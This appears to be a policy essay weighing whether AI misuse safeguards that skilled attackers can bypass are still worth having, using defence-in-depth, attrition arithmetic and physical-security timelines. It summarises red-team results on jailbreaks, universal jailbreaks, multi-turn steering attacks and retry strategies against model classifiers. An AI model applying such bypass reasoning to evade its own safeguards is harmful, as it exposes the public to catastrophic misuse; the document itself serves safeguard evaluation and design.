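# When an imperfect safeguard against catastrophic misuse is worth having

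## The question and the two positions

A safeguard against misuse is a deliberate barrier to keep people from doing harm with a technology. Companies put several on their AI models, but all those devised so far are surmountable, meaning that at least some attackers can get past them with enough skill, money or patience. People who work on AI policy disagree about what a surmountable safeguard is worth when the potential harm is catastrophic.

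Suppose a company runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it. The company has added a filter, a program that checks each question about biology and blocks it if it looks like a step towards a weapon. The filter blocks most such questions. A student with a grudge and an incomplete plan is refused, tries twice more and gives up, but a trained virologist with the same purpose keeps trying for three weeks and gets the help she wanted. The company also pays to run the filter, which occasionally blocks a vaccine researcher with a legitimate question. Is the filter worth having?

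The student and the virologist are invented, but the setting is real. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A company can often tell from a conversation only that the research could support a weapon, since someone developing a treatment may ask the same question.

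The filter stopped the student and let the virologist through. Whether it was useless depends on facts the story leaves out. Could the student ever have made a weapon? Did anyone at the company notice three weeks of blocked questions? Would the virologist have turned to another firm's model if the filter had stopped her? Did trusting the filter lead the company to sell a more capable model than it otherwise would have?

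### Basic terms

*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic or the failure of critical infrastructure. This excludes accidents and damage that an AI system does without anyone asking for it. A *barrier* is anything that makes a harmful act harder, slower, more expensive or more visible. Fences, rules and software can all be barriers.

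*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from having the AI model. Suppose that a group would succeed 2 times in 100 with textbooks and a search engine, and 5 times in 100 with a model's help. The uplift is then 3 in 100. A perfect safeguard on the model would remove that uplift, but the group would still have the 2 in 100 chance it had without the model. In a February 2026 paper quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison between novices who have a language model and novices who have only the internet.

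The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review on which more than 100 experts advised, applies a similar comparison to whole models. It uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up over many releases.

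A *hosted model* runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, who can filter its inputs and outputs and monitor how people use it. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it unsupervised. Bengio and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible. A website can take the file down, which will deter many casual users, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

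Providers of hosted models rely mainly on five kinds of safeguard. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to turn down dangerous requests, often by exposing it to attacks devised for the training. A *classifier* is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous; the filter in the example is one. Account monitoring checks a customer's activity over time for signs of malicious use, so that the provider can close the account. Under vetted access, the provider checks who a customer is before giving them access to the riskier functions. Companies also protect the weights against theft, because a thief could train the refusals out of the model and run it without the classifier, monitoring or vetting, which remain on the company's servers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

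The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts limits on what a model can do in the first place as a barrier to misuse, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*. Someone planning a chemical or biological attack must still obtain materials that other people may control.

### Where defence in depth comes from

So the company need not rely on its filter alone, and people who defend an imperfect safeguard usually first point out that it is one of several. This approach, called *defence in depth*, uses several barriers so that the failure of one does not by itself let the harm happen.

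In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the idea to the French and German armies of the First World War. They dug a deep system of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who took the first trench would not have broken through the front.

Engineers borrowed the vocabulary during the Second World War. At Hanford, in Washington State, the people responsible for the first plutonium reactors feared an explosive release of radiation and set up "lines of defense" against it: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, argued in a report on large power plants that even the destruction of a reactor core would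 not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The NRC (2016) treats these words as central to the doctrine as engineers have practised it since. The phrase "defense in depth" itself seems to date from 1958, and Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used or defined the phrase consistently.

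An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the doctrine a full and strict form in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). It has five levels:

1. Careful design and construction keep faults from arising.
2. Control and surveillance systems catch the faults that arise anyway.
3. Engineered safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.
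4. Accident management limits the severe accidents that go beyond the plan.
5. Emergency teams outside the plant reduce the harm from any radiation that escapes.

In defence in depth, each level comes into play when the one before it fails. Two of the group's rules are relevant to AI. The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next, and an operator may not keep running the plant with one level missing on the grounds that the others remain.

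Most people now associate this idea with the *Swiss cheese model* of James Reason, a psychologist who worked on accidents in complex systems, including medical ones. In the model, barriers are slices of cheese with holes, and a hazard does harm only when the holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, explains that the holes open and close at random, and that the model directs attention to chance and away from deliberate action. He also quizzed people interested in the quality of health care about the model. Of the 85 who said they knew it well, 76 recognized that plugging a hole makes a system safer. The case for an imperfect safeguard is a case for adding a slice, but only 27 recognized that this also makes a system safer.

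AI researchers have adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the Swiss cheese model. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as a strategy of "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Their layers include measures well outside the AI model, such as controls on the reagents that a biological attack would require. In an update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) sort the layers by stage, from training through deployment and later monitoring to society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents a broadly similar layered strategy for biology.

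The word "independent" is important in the definition because barriers that share a weakness can all fail together (a *common-cause failure*). Their holes then line up more often than chance would predict, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) remarks of hospitals. A developer therefore has to find out whether two safeguards on the same model really are independent.

### Accidents and attackers

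A person who means harm can look for holes in a safeguard, choose when and how to attack, and learn from each failure. They may need to succeed only once. In an accident, a pump may break down while the backup power is off, or an earthquake may hit a building's weakest wall, but nobody chose the time or place.

A failure rate means something different when someone is looking for the failures. A safety valve that sticks once in every hundred emergencies will work in the other 99. A filter that misses one dangerous request in every hundred is as reliable only if each attacker tries once. Against someone who keeps trying, one in a hundred is closer to a measure of how long the search will take. Bengio and colleagues illustrate defence in depth with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works every time, but this case resembles the valve because a virus doesn't plan.

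The difference also helps the defender in some ways. Unlike earthquakes, attackers can be discouraged or arrested. They get bored, run out of money, fall out with their accomplices, and leave traces that investigators can follow. A barrier that only causes delay may therefore be quite useful against a burglar, provided that someone is on the way, even if it may be useless against a flood.

People who protect nuclear plants from intruders already reason this way. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, observes that designers have extensive guidance on defence in depth against accidents but no comparable guidance on independent levels of defence in security. He argues that the fences and doors of a protected site all serve to detect or delay an intruder, and that both functions need an accompanying response, so the barriers are not independent layers in the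 safety engineer's sense. A safeguard on an AI model also faces an adversary, so Gregoire's account of what fences are for fits it better than the Swiss cheese model does.

### The two arguments

The reasoning in favour of the leaky filter may be called the surmountable-safeguard argument. The phrase describes a line of reasoning and is not an established name in the literature. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

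1. The safeguard stops some attackers who would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.
2. It slows or exposes the attackers whom it does not stop.
3. Somebody uses the time and the warning, either to catch the attacker or to strengthen the defences.
4. The costs of the safeguard, including refused research and any new risk it brings, are smaller than these gains.

Therefore the safeguard is worth having, although some attackers can pass it.

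Stopping people is a benefit in itself, but slowing them down helps only if somebody uses the extra time. That time can be short, as when an investigator follows up a run of blocked questions, or it can be the *adaptation buffer*, the policy researcher Helen Toner's term for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. Either benefit can support the argument, so it may still hold if one of them is disproved.

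As for costs, the size of the harm helps the defender a great deal. If a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in ten thousand, it saves a hundred lives a year on average, which will pay for much expense and annoyance. But the same multiplication applies to any risk that the safeguard adds, and here the opponents have their opening. Their argument also has steps:

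1. The attackers who could cause a catastrophe get through, because the skill, money and patience that make them dangerous also get them past the safeguard.
2. Capable attackers who do not get through go elsewhere, to another model or to a route without AI (*substitution*).
3. People who believe that the safeguard protects them expose themselves to more danger (*risk compensation*).

Therefore the safeguard prevents little, and it may leave everyone worse off.

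If dangerous attackers get through or go elsewhere, the safeguard is close to useless, and even modest drawbacks count against it. To show that it is harmful, the opponents also need the claim about false confidence.

Both sides accept that the safeguard can be bypassed, so a researcher who demonstrates a new jailbreak has not settled the dispute. It also matters how many other people could have found the jailbreak, how long it took, and whether the provider noticed it happening.

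The two sides disagree most directly about whom the filter stops. The opponents in effect rank attackers on a single scale of competence, from the student to the virologist, and suppose that the filter stops only those at the bottom. Defenders can reply that growing a pathogen and getting past a model's safeguards are different skills, and that someone may be good at one and bad at the other. Settling this requires evidence of how closely the two skills go together among people who might actually attempt an attack. The more closely they do, the weaker the defenders' first premise and the stronger the opponents'.

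Attackers' ability to switch to another model weakens the claim that a safeguard delays them, as well as the claim that it stops them. An attacker who leaves at the first refusal for an equally good model loses little time and gives the provider very little to notice. Defenders of the safeguard must therefore show that the alternatives are worse, more expensive or riskier to use. Testing the filter alone cannot show this, because it depends on what other models are on the market.

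Neither of the opponents' two claims about attackers affects the premise that somebody uses the time. That premise can fail through ordinary neglect, even if the attacker does nothing clever. False confidence is one possible cause of such neglect, so the opponents' third premise could weaken the defenders' case in two ways. False confidence is itself a risk of having the safeguard, and it may also waste the delay that the safeguard provides. In the example, the delay would be wasted if the company's staff stopped reading the log of blocked questions because the filter seemed to block them so well.

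## How a passable barrier reduces the number of successful attackers

Most people who begin something difficult never finish it, and this is also true of attackers. A barrier makes an attack more difficult, so fewer attackers finish. This effect, called *attrition*, is the simplest way a safeguard that some people can pass may still prevent a catastrophe.

### How attackers drop out

Every attacker has a limit on the time, money and effort they can and will spend on getting past a barrier. How much they need to spend depends on the person. A programmer who enjoys puzzles may find a jailbreak in an evening, while someone else needs a month. An attacker gets through if they need to spend less than their limit. Suppose a jailbreak would take a man twenty hours. The barrier stops him if he would give up after ten, but only delays him if he would keep trying for a month. Making the barrier harder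 to pass therefore stops the people who would have got through before but whose limits are now too low.

Attackers' limits vary enormously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's current flagship model, covers threats from lone individuals, non-state groups, insiders and state programmes, and RAND's analysts classify attackers in their own way. A state programme can pay several people to work on a jailbreak for months, while a lone individual may have only his evenings and his own money.

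Some attackers give up when they meet a barrier. Others carry on and make a mistake, because every step the barrier adds is another chance to fail. If it adds ten steps and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one right, he has only about a 35% chance of getting them all right. A clumsy jailbreak may also make an AI model's answers less accurate, and a novice has no way of telling when an answer is wrong. This loss of accuracy is unreliable protection, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that its testers' jailbreaks drew out answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

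Uncertainty deters some other people from starting at all. An attacker cannot know how long the barrier will delay him, whether the help he gets will be any good, or whether someone is watching. Someone who would spend three months on a plan he thinks has a 10% chance of success may not spend them on one he thinks has a 2% chance. People who never start leave no blocked requests in a log, so nobody can count them. Deterrence is therefore easy for a safeguard's defenders to exaggerate. It probably works worst on fanatics, who have the least to lose.

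### A worked example

How much a barrier reduces the risk depends on how dangerous the attackers it stops are, as well as how many it stops. If a thousand novices each have a 0.01% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack and five experts each have a 2% chance, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2, with 0.1 from the novices (1,000 × 0.0001) and 0.1 from the experts (5 × 0.02). A barrier that stops 90% of the novices and none of the experts lowers the novices' contribution to 0.01 and the total to 0.11, a cut of 45%.

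This barrier stopped 900 of 1,005 attackers, or about 90%, but prevented only 45% of the expected harm, so both sides of the dispute can cite an accurate figure. If a group has *N* attackers, each with a chance *p* of succeeding without the barrier, and the barrier stops a share *b* of them, the expected number who succeed is *N* × *p* × (1 − *b*). Adding this up over all groups gives the total. The percentage reduction in expected harm is the average of the shares stopped, weighted by each group's expected harm without the barrier rather than by its size.

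The expected number of successes is slightly higher than the chance of a catastrophe, because more than one attack might succeed. If the attackers act independently, the barrier lowers the chance of at least one success from about 18% to about 10.5%.

All the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. In the table below, each row after the first changes only one thing about the example.

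| Case | Expected successes without the barrier | With the barrier | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 0.11 | 45% |
| Novices have a 0.001% chance each | 0.11 | 0.101 | 8% |
| Experts have a 10% chance each | 0.6 | 0.51 | 15% |
| Novices have a 0.1% chance each | 1.1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| The barrier also stops one expert in five | 0.2 | 0.09 | 55% |

If novices are nearly harmless or experts are very dangerous, the barrier does little, as its opponents claim. Past biological attacks give this view some support. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the main suspect was a veteran researcher at an Army laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with many followers, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but the attack is not known to have killed anyone. Two cases are too few to establish how much more dangerous experts are than novices,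 but they suggest that training matters a lot.

An AI model may change the ratio, which is the main reason to worry about novices. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high among those who used leading models as among those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Building a weapon takes much more than a feasible protocol. Still, the more models help novices, the more valuable it is to have a barrier that stops nine in ten of them. If models raised the novices' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, the example would move from the first row of the table to the fourth, and the same barrier would prevent 82% of the expected successes instead of 45%.

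The example has so far assumed that a blocked novice abandons the attack, but a safeguard removes only the uplift from the model. Suppose instead that he carries on with textbooks and has a 0.004% chance of success without the model, and that each expert would have a 1.8% chance without it. The 900 blocked novices then still add 0.036 to the expected number of successful attackers, and the total with the barrier is 0.146, which is 27% lower than without it. If the model didn't exist, the total would be 0.13, so the model added only 0.07, and the barrier removed 0.054 of that, or 77%. Experts who pass the barrier count less against the safeguard if they already had most of their chance of success without the model.

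So it matters whom a model helps. In biology, OpenAI separates a "High" capability level, where the concern is a novice pursuing a known pathogen, from a "Critical" level, where the concern is an expert pursuing a new one. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on its four current tests for the Critical level. Those thresholds rest largely on the judgement of OpenAI's staff and outside experts, and a later model may well exceed them. Once a model gives experts substantial help, a barrier that stops only novices leaves most of that help available to experts.

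The calculation also assumes that the hundred novices who get through are no more dangerous than the 900 who do not. Opponents would deny this, because they expect laboratory skill and skill at passing filters to go together. If the hundred held half of the novices' combined chance of success, the original total would fall only from 0.2 to 0.15, a cut of 25% instead of 45%. If they held all of it, the barrier would stop 900 people without reducing the total.

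### The objection from repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. Suppose a filter lets through one forbidden request in a thousand. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% after a hundred tries, 63% after a thousand and 95% after three thousand. At three minutes each, a thousand tries take fifty hours, so it seems that one person could defeat an apparently excellent filter in little more than a working week.

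The calculation is correct, but it fits the attrition model better than the objection suggests. The filter stops about 99.5% of people who give up after five tries and about 37% of those who make a thousand. If a thousand novices make five tries each, about five will get something through, and at least one almost certainly will. A journalist could truthfully report that the filter had failed, but those five would still be novices, each with a very small chance of carrying out an attack.

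The 63% figure's weakest assumption is that each try is independent. A failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that every attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance on every try. It could also mean that one attacker in a thousand knows a trick that always works and the rest always fail. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a person who makes a thousand tries has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Real filters probably fall somewhere in between. Repeating the same question usually brings the same refusal, which favours the defender, but an attacker who studies the refusals and changes his approach does better on later tries. The provider may also notice him and close his account, which limits how many tries he gets.

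Testers have begun to score models over repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, also counted repeated attempts when it tested attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. It estimated that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas single-attempt scores would have made both models look safer.

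Needing help repeatedly can also work against an attacker. OpenAI supposes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help many times, with troubleshooting fitted to his own difficulties, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of its defences. Even a poor filter would be very effective if nobody could retry. If an attacker needs twenty answers, the filter blocks one request in five, and he can ask each question only once, he gets all twenty answers about 1% of the time. If he can ask each question up to three times, his chance rises to 85%, but he leaves about five blocked requests that someone could notice.

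A *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, removes this advantage. An attacker who has found one can ask all twenty questions with little more effort than it took to ask the first. The more careful tests of AI safeguards therefore focus more on how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak than on how often a single request gets through.

### What tests of AI safeguards have found

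An early large test of this kind concerned Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In results Anthropic published in early 2025, 183 outside participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten. The prototype also refused a great many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for about a week in February 2025. Four people got that version to answer all eight of its forbidden questions, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

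The UK AI Security Institute has since measured the effort needed to bypass the safeguards on several companies' models. It compared the defences against biological misuse of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while experts needed more than seven hours, roughly forty times the effort, to break the later one and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The institute credits additional layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and companies fixing jailbreaks more quickly once they learned of them. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

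Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement was uneven. Some recent models still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Biology was the best-defended subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Xander Davies put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific reasoning explained less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences. A forty-fold improvement therefore depends largely on whether a company chooses to do that work.

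Experts were still getting past safeguards in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in tasks where the model acted over many steps.

The results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are much better. The company first tested the model without the classifiers normally used with it, on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past its safety training. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cyberattack prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 5.8% and 59% respectively. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were aimed at earlier models. To guard against the possibility that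 Astra had simply learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training.

Even stopping 97.3% of attack prompts would give little protection on its own, because an attacker with 25 independent prompts of the same quality would have about an even chance of getting one through. But in normal use the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI had four private organizations attack the model with its safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing cyberattacks, and the company added countermeasures. In one part of that search, running the model under attack took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI still expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist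 for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them expensive to find.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, separately tested Astra with a set of safeguards switched on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

A *Wall Street Journal* report published on 25 July 2026 counts against this (date from CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. They gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions and received potentially dangerous answers. The Next Web reports a success rate of up to 88% for the attacks. Amy Chang,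 who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the *Journal* that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

### Why the figures differ

Cisco's researchers, the government experts and the four specialist firms were attempting different things, which helps explain why their results differ so much. Cisco's researchers succeeded in five turns of conversation, which take a few minutes, while the government experts needed seven hours and the four firms failed.

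Cisco's researchers counted an attack as successful when a chatbot gave a potentially dangerous answer. The UK AI Security Institute required a method that worked reliably across many malicious requests and gave answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model. OpenAI's outside testers had to show that a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that the company's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak had damaged the model's abilities. An attack that drew one alarming paragraph from a chatbot and then stopped working would count in Cisco's test and probably in neither of the others.

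A model may comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is inaccurate or that a novice cannot use, as the institute cautions about its own results. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, making a similar argument that there is an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need in order to act. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is sound. However, biology and terrorism experts who read some of ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations about poisons and biological weapons judged some of the information dangerously accurate, according to Digital Trends.

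OpenAI's refusal rates are for Astra without its classifiers, while SecureBio tested a protected version. Despite the added protection, SecureBio measured a lower refusal rate, 82.9% against OpenAI's 97.3%. The two organizations used different questions and drew the line between harmful and harmless differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. SecureBio had also noted that the answers the previous model did not refuse varied greatly in how risky they were.

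Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts that it considers higher-risk, so two testers may face different safeguards on a model with the same name. Cisco's findings appeared more than a month before Astra's release, so they cannot show how well the safeguards on Astra's public version work. Astra's results also don't refute those findings for the earlier chatbots.

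Finally, the testers differed in their access and their incentives. OpenAI gave its outside testers more information than a customer would see, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Its internal testers could also read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. If testers with this help fail to get past the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if testers without it fail. But OpenAI also chose the testers, set the criteria and published the outcome for a product it was about to sell. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and has no reason to understate the danger. The institute sells neither kind of product, which is a reason to give the most weight to the hours it reported, although its published comparison is older than Astra.

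### From hours to attackers

These tests measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, usually for an expert, not how many attackers it stops. Estimating that number with the attrition model also requires knowing how much effort attackers will make before giving up. If 95% of them give up within ten minutes, the weaker of the institute's two systems already stops that 95%, and the stronger one can stop at most the remaining 5% as well. If all of them are ready to work for a month, neither system stops anybody. The stronger system takes forty times as much effort to pass, but it stops many more people only if many would work long enough to pass the weaker system and give up before passing the stronger one.

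Very little is known about those limits. The *Journal* reported that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Many people therefore ask such questions, but some may be novelists or bored teenagers, and we can't tell from a question how long the person would have persisted after a refusal.

Seven hours may be a small obstacle for a well-organized group planning mass murder, but that is how long it took specialists who break safeguards for a living. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. A novice at jailbreaking can still be an expert in another field. The virologist in the opening example had no experience with jailbreaks, so the filter held her up for three weeks.

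She would have needed much less time if somebody had already published a working jailbreak. Each attacker then only has to find and copy it, however long the inventor took. The institute's ten-minute result was an example of this, since the expert used a weakness that was already public. Suppose that, in the worked example, publication raises the share of novices who get through from 10% to 80%. The barrier then reduces the number of successful attackers by 10% instead of 45%, although the safeguard itself has not changed.

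The number of attackers a safeguard stops therefore depends on how quickly the company learns of a new jailbreak and fixes it. Anthropic says it protects its more closely guarded models partly with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and a rapid-response process. OpenAI retested previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, and none produced a working attack that met its benchmark's standard. Companies can make such repairs only on models they host. Even on those models, the barrier is low for everyone from the time a jailbreak spreads until the company fixes it, and a patient attacker can wait for such a period.

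## How delay works together with detection and response

The filter in the opening example delayed the virologist by three weeks, which helps only if somebody uses the time. The fullest theory of how to use it comes from people who guard buildings, especially nuclear sites. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has worked on this theory since the 1970s. Its trainers divide the protection of a building into detection, delay and response, and much of what they teach concerns the order in which these happen.

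### The timeline of an intrusion

Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a course for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, breaks an attack down into five moments:

1. The intruder starts.
2. A sensor gives the first alarm.
3. Someone checks the alarm and judges it to be real.
4. Guards reach the intruder and interrupt him.
5. The intruder completes his task, if nobody has stopped him.

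The guards succeed only if they arrive before the intruder would have finished. The trainers do not count an alarm as detection until someone has checked it, because a fox can set off a sensor as easily as a burglar can. The intruder keeps making progress during the check, which is almost immediate by camera but takes minutes if the site sends a guard to look.

Delay helps the guards only if it comes after detection. Suppose a wall takes all night to tunnel through and the nearest sensor is on the far side. The guards set out only when the intruder reaches the sensor, so his night of digging gives them no extra time. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), the current guide to alarm systems on US military sites, applies this rule to every security strategy. The unwatched wall may still turn back people who lack the tools or the patience, as in the attrition model,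 but it is useless against those who keep digging.

Designers therefore put sensors near the perimeter and the strongest barriers near whatever they are protecting. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) shows three cases in which the guards arrive after the intruder has finished: too little delay, late detection and a slow response. *Timely detection* means noticing the intruder while the remaining barriers will still delay him for longer than the guards need to reach him.

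### A building with five obstacles

The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an earlier design manual the department has since withdrawn, gives times for an example intrusion. An intruder climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks into a building and then through a hardened inner door, and needs three minutes in the room behind it. The manual gives a range for most of these steps and a total of 8 minutes 39 seconds. It doesn't state the width of the open ground, but a width of 600 feet and the midpoint of each range give exactly that total.

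| Step | Time in the manual | Time assumed here | Clock at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 8–10 seconds | 9 seconds | 0:09 |
| Cross open ground | 10 feet per second | 60 seconds | 1:09 |
| Break through the outer door | 1–2 minutes | 90 seconds | 2:39 |
| Break through the inner door | 2–4 minutes | 3 minutes | 5:39 |
| Work inside the room | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 8:39 |

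Guards who need eleven minutes to arrive will be too late wherever the intruder triggers the alarm. Guards who need five minutes will arrive in time only if the alarm sounds early enough. If it sounds as the intruder drops from the fence, they arrive at 5:09 and find him still working on the inner door. If it sounds only when the inner door gives way, they arrive at 10:39, two minutes after he has finished.

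The walls, doors and guards are the same in both cases. With the late alarm, 5 minutes 39 seconds of the delay, about two-thirds of the total, does not help the guards. A taller fence or a stronger outer door would not help them either. They would need an earlier alarm, a faster response, or more than two extra minutes of delay inside the room, perhaps from a safe.

The early alarm leaves only half a minute to spare if the aim is to keep the intruder out of the room. The Department of Defense distinguishes preventing an object's destruction from preventing its "compromise", which may happen as soon as an intruder reaches it. A spy only has to read a secret document, while someone stealing a heavy machine still has to get it out of the building.

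### The critical detection point

In security engineering, the *critical detection point* is the last point on an intruder's route where the remaining delay still exceeds the guards' response time, so that an alarm there lets them arrive in time. In the example, if the guards are five minutes away and each door has a sensor that reacts when it opens, this point is the outer door. Six minutes of delay remain when it opens, but only three remain when the inner door does. A sensor on the inner door may help the police find the intruder later, but it cannot help the guards stop him.

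To finish his task, the intruder must escape notice at every point up to and including the critical one. If the sensors work independently and detect him with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ at the critical detection point, the chance that the guards hear of him in time is

*P*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

Engineers call this the *probability of interruption*. Suppose the sensors at the fence and on the open ground each detect half of all intruders, and the one on the outer door detects 90%. The chance that all three miss an intruder is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%, so the probability of interruption is 97.5%.

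If the guards move to a station seven minutes away, the six minutes of delay after the outer door are no longer enough, so the critical detection point moves back to the open ground and the probability of interruption falls to 75%. If they are eleven minutes away, the probability is zero, however good the sensors are. A small change in response time can therefore matter a great deal or not at all. Guards who took five and a half minutes instead of five, for example, would do just as well against an intruder who needed to finish his work in the room.

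*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented an early version of this calculation that could run on a programmable pocket calculator. A textbook account of the *EASI Model* multiplies the chance of detection by the chance that the alarm reaches the guards. In the example, if the one person who relays the alarms is asleep one night in ten, all three sensors are useless on those nights, and the probability of interruption falls from 97.5% to about 88%. Adding more sensors could not raise it above 90%.

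A sensible intruder takes the worst-defended route into a building. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), trainees calculate the probability of interrupting an intruder on a given path and look for the most vulnerable path through a site. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* requires every part of a protective shell, including its doors, floor and roof, to delay an intruder for the same length of time, because a thick wall adds no delay if the intruder can get in faster through an ordinary window.

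Later work by Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticises the simplest form of the method, which adds up the time for each task, for ignoring uncertainty in those times and the way an attacker's efficiency falls over a long series of tasks. *Stochastic multi-path vulnerability assessment* lets the critical detection point move from one simulated attack to the next, which gives a wider spread of results than a fixed point does. In the example, guards who usually take five minutes but take seven on one night in five would interrupt about 93% of intruders, while a designer who used only the usual time would expect them to interrupt 97.5%.

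Even guards who arrive in time may lose the fight. Gordon and Wyss (2005) therefore treat *neutralization*, defeating an attacker the guards have reached, as a separate probability. If guards interrupt 97.5% of intruders and defeat half of those, the system stops slightly less than half of all intruders. The distinction matters for AI models because the usual response, closing an account, interrupts the user but leaves them free to come back.

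### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, applied the same reasoning to computer networks in 1999 and called it *time-based security*. Under his rule, *P* > *D* + *R*, a system is secure if its protection holds (*P*) for longer than the defenders need to detect the attack (*D*) and react to it (*R*).

He explains the rule with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, so protection time is zero. The alarm takes a second to go off and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the robbers have about 121 seconds. The owner can't claim the shop is secure, but he can estimate how much a robber could carry off in that time and lock away the best pieces.

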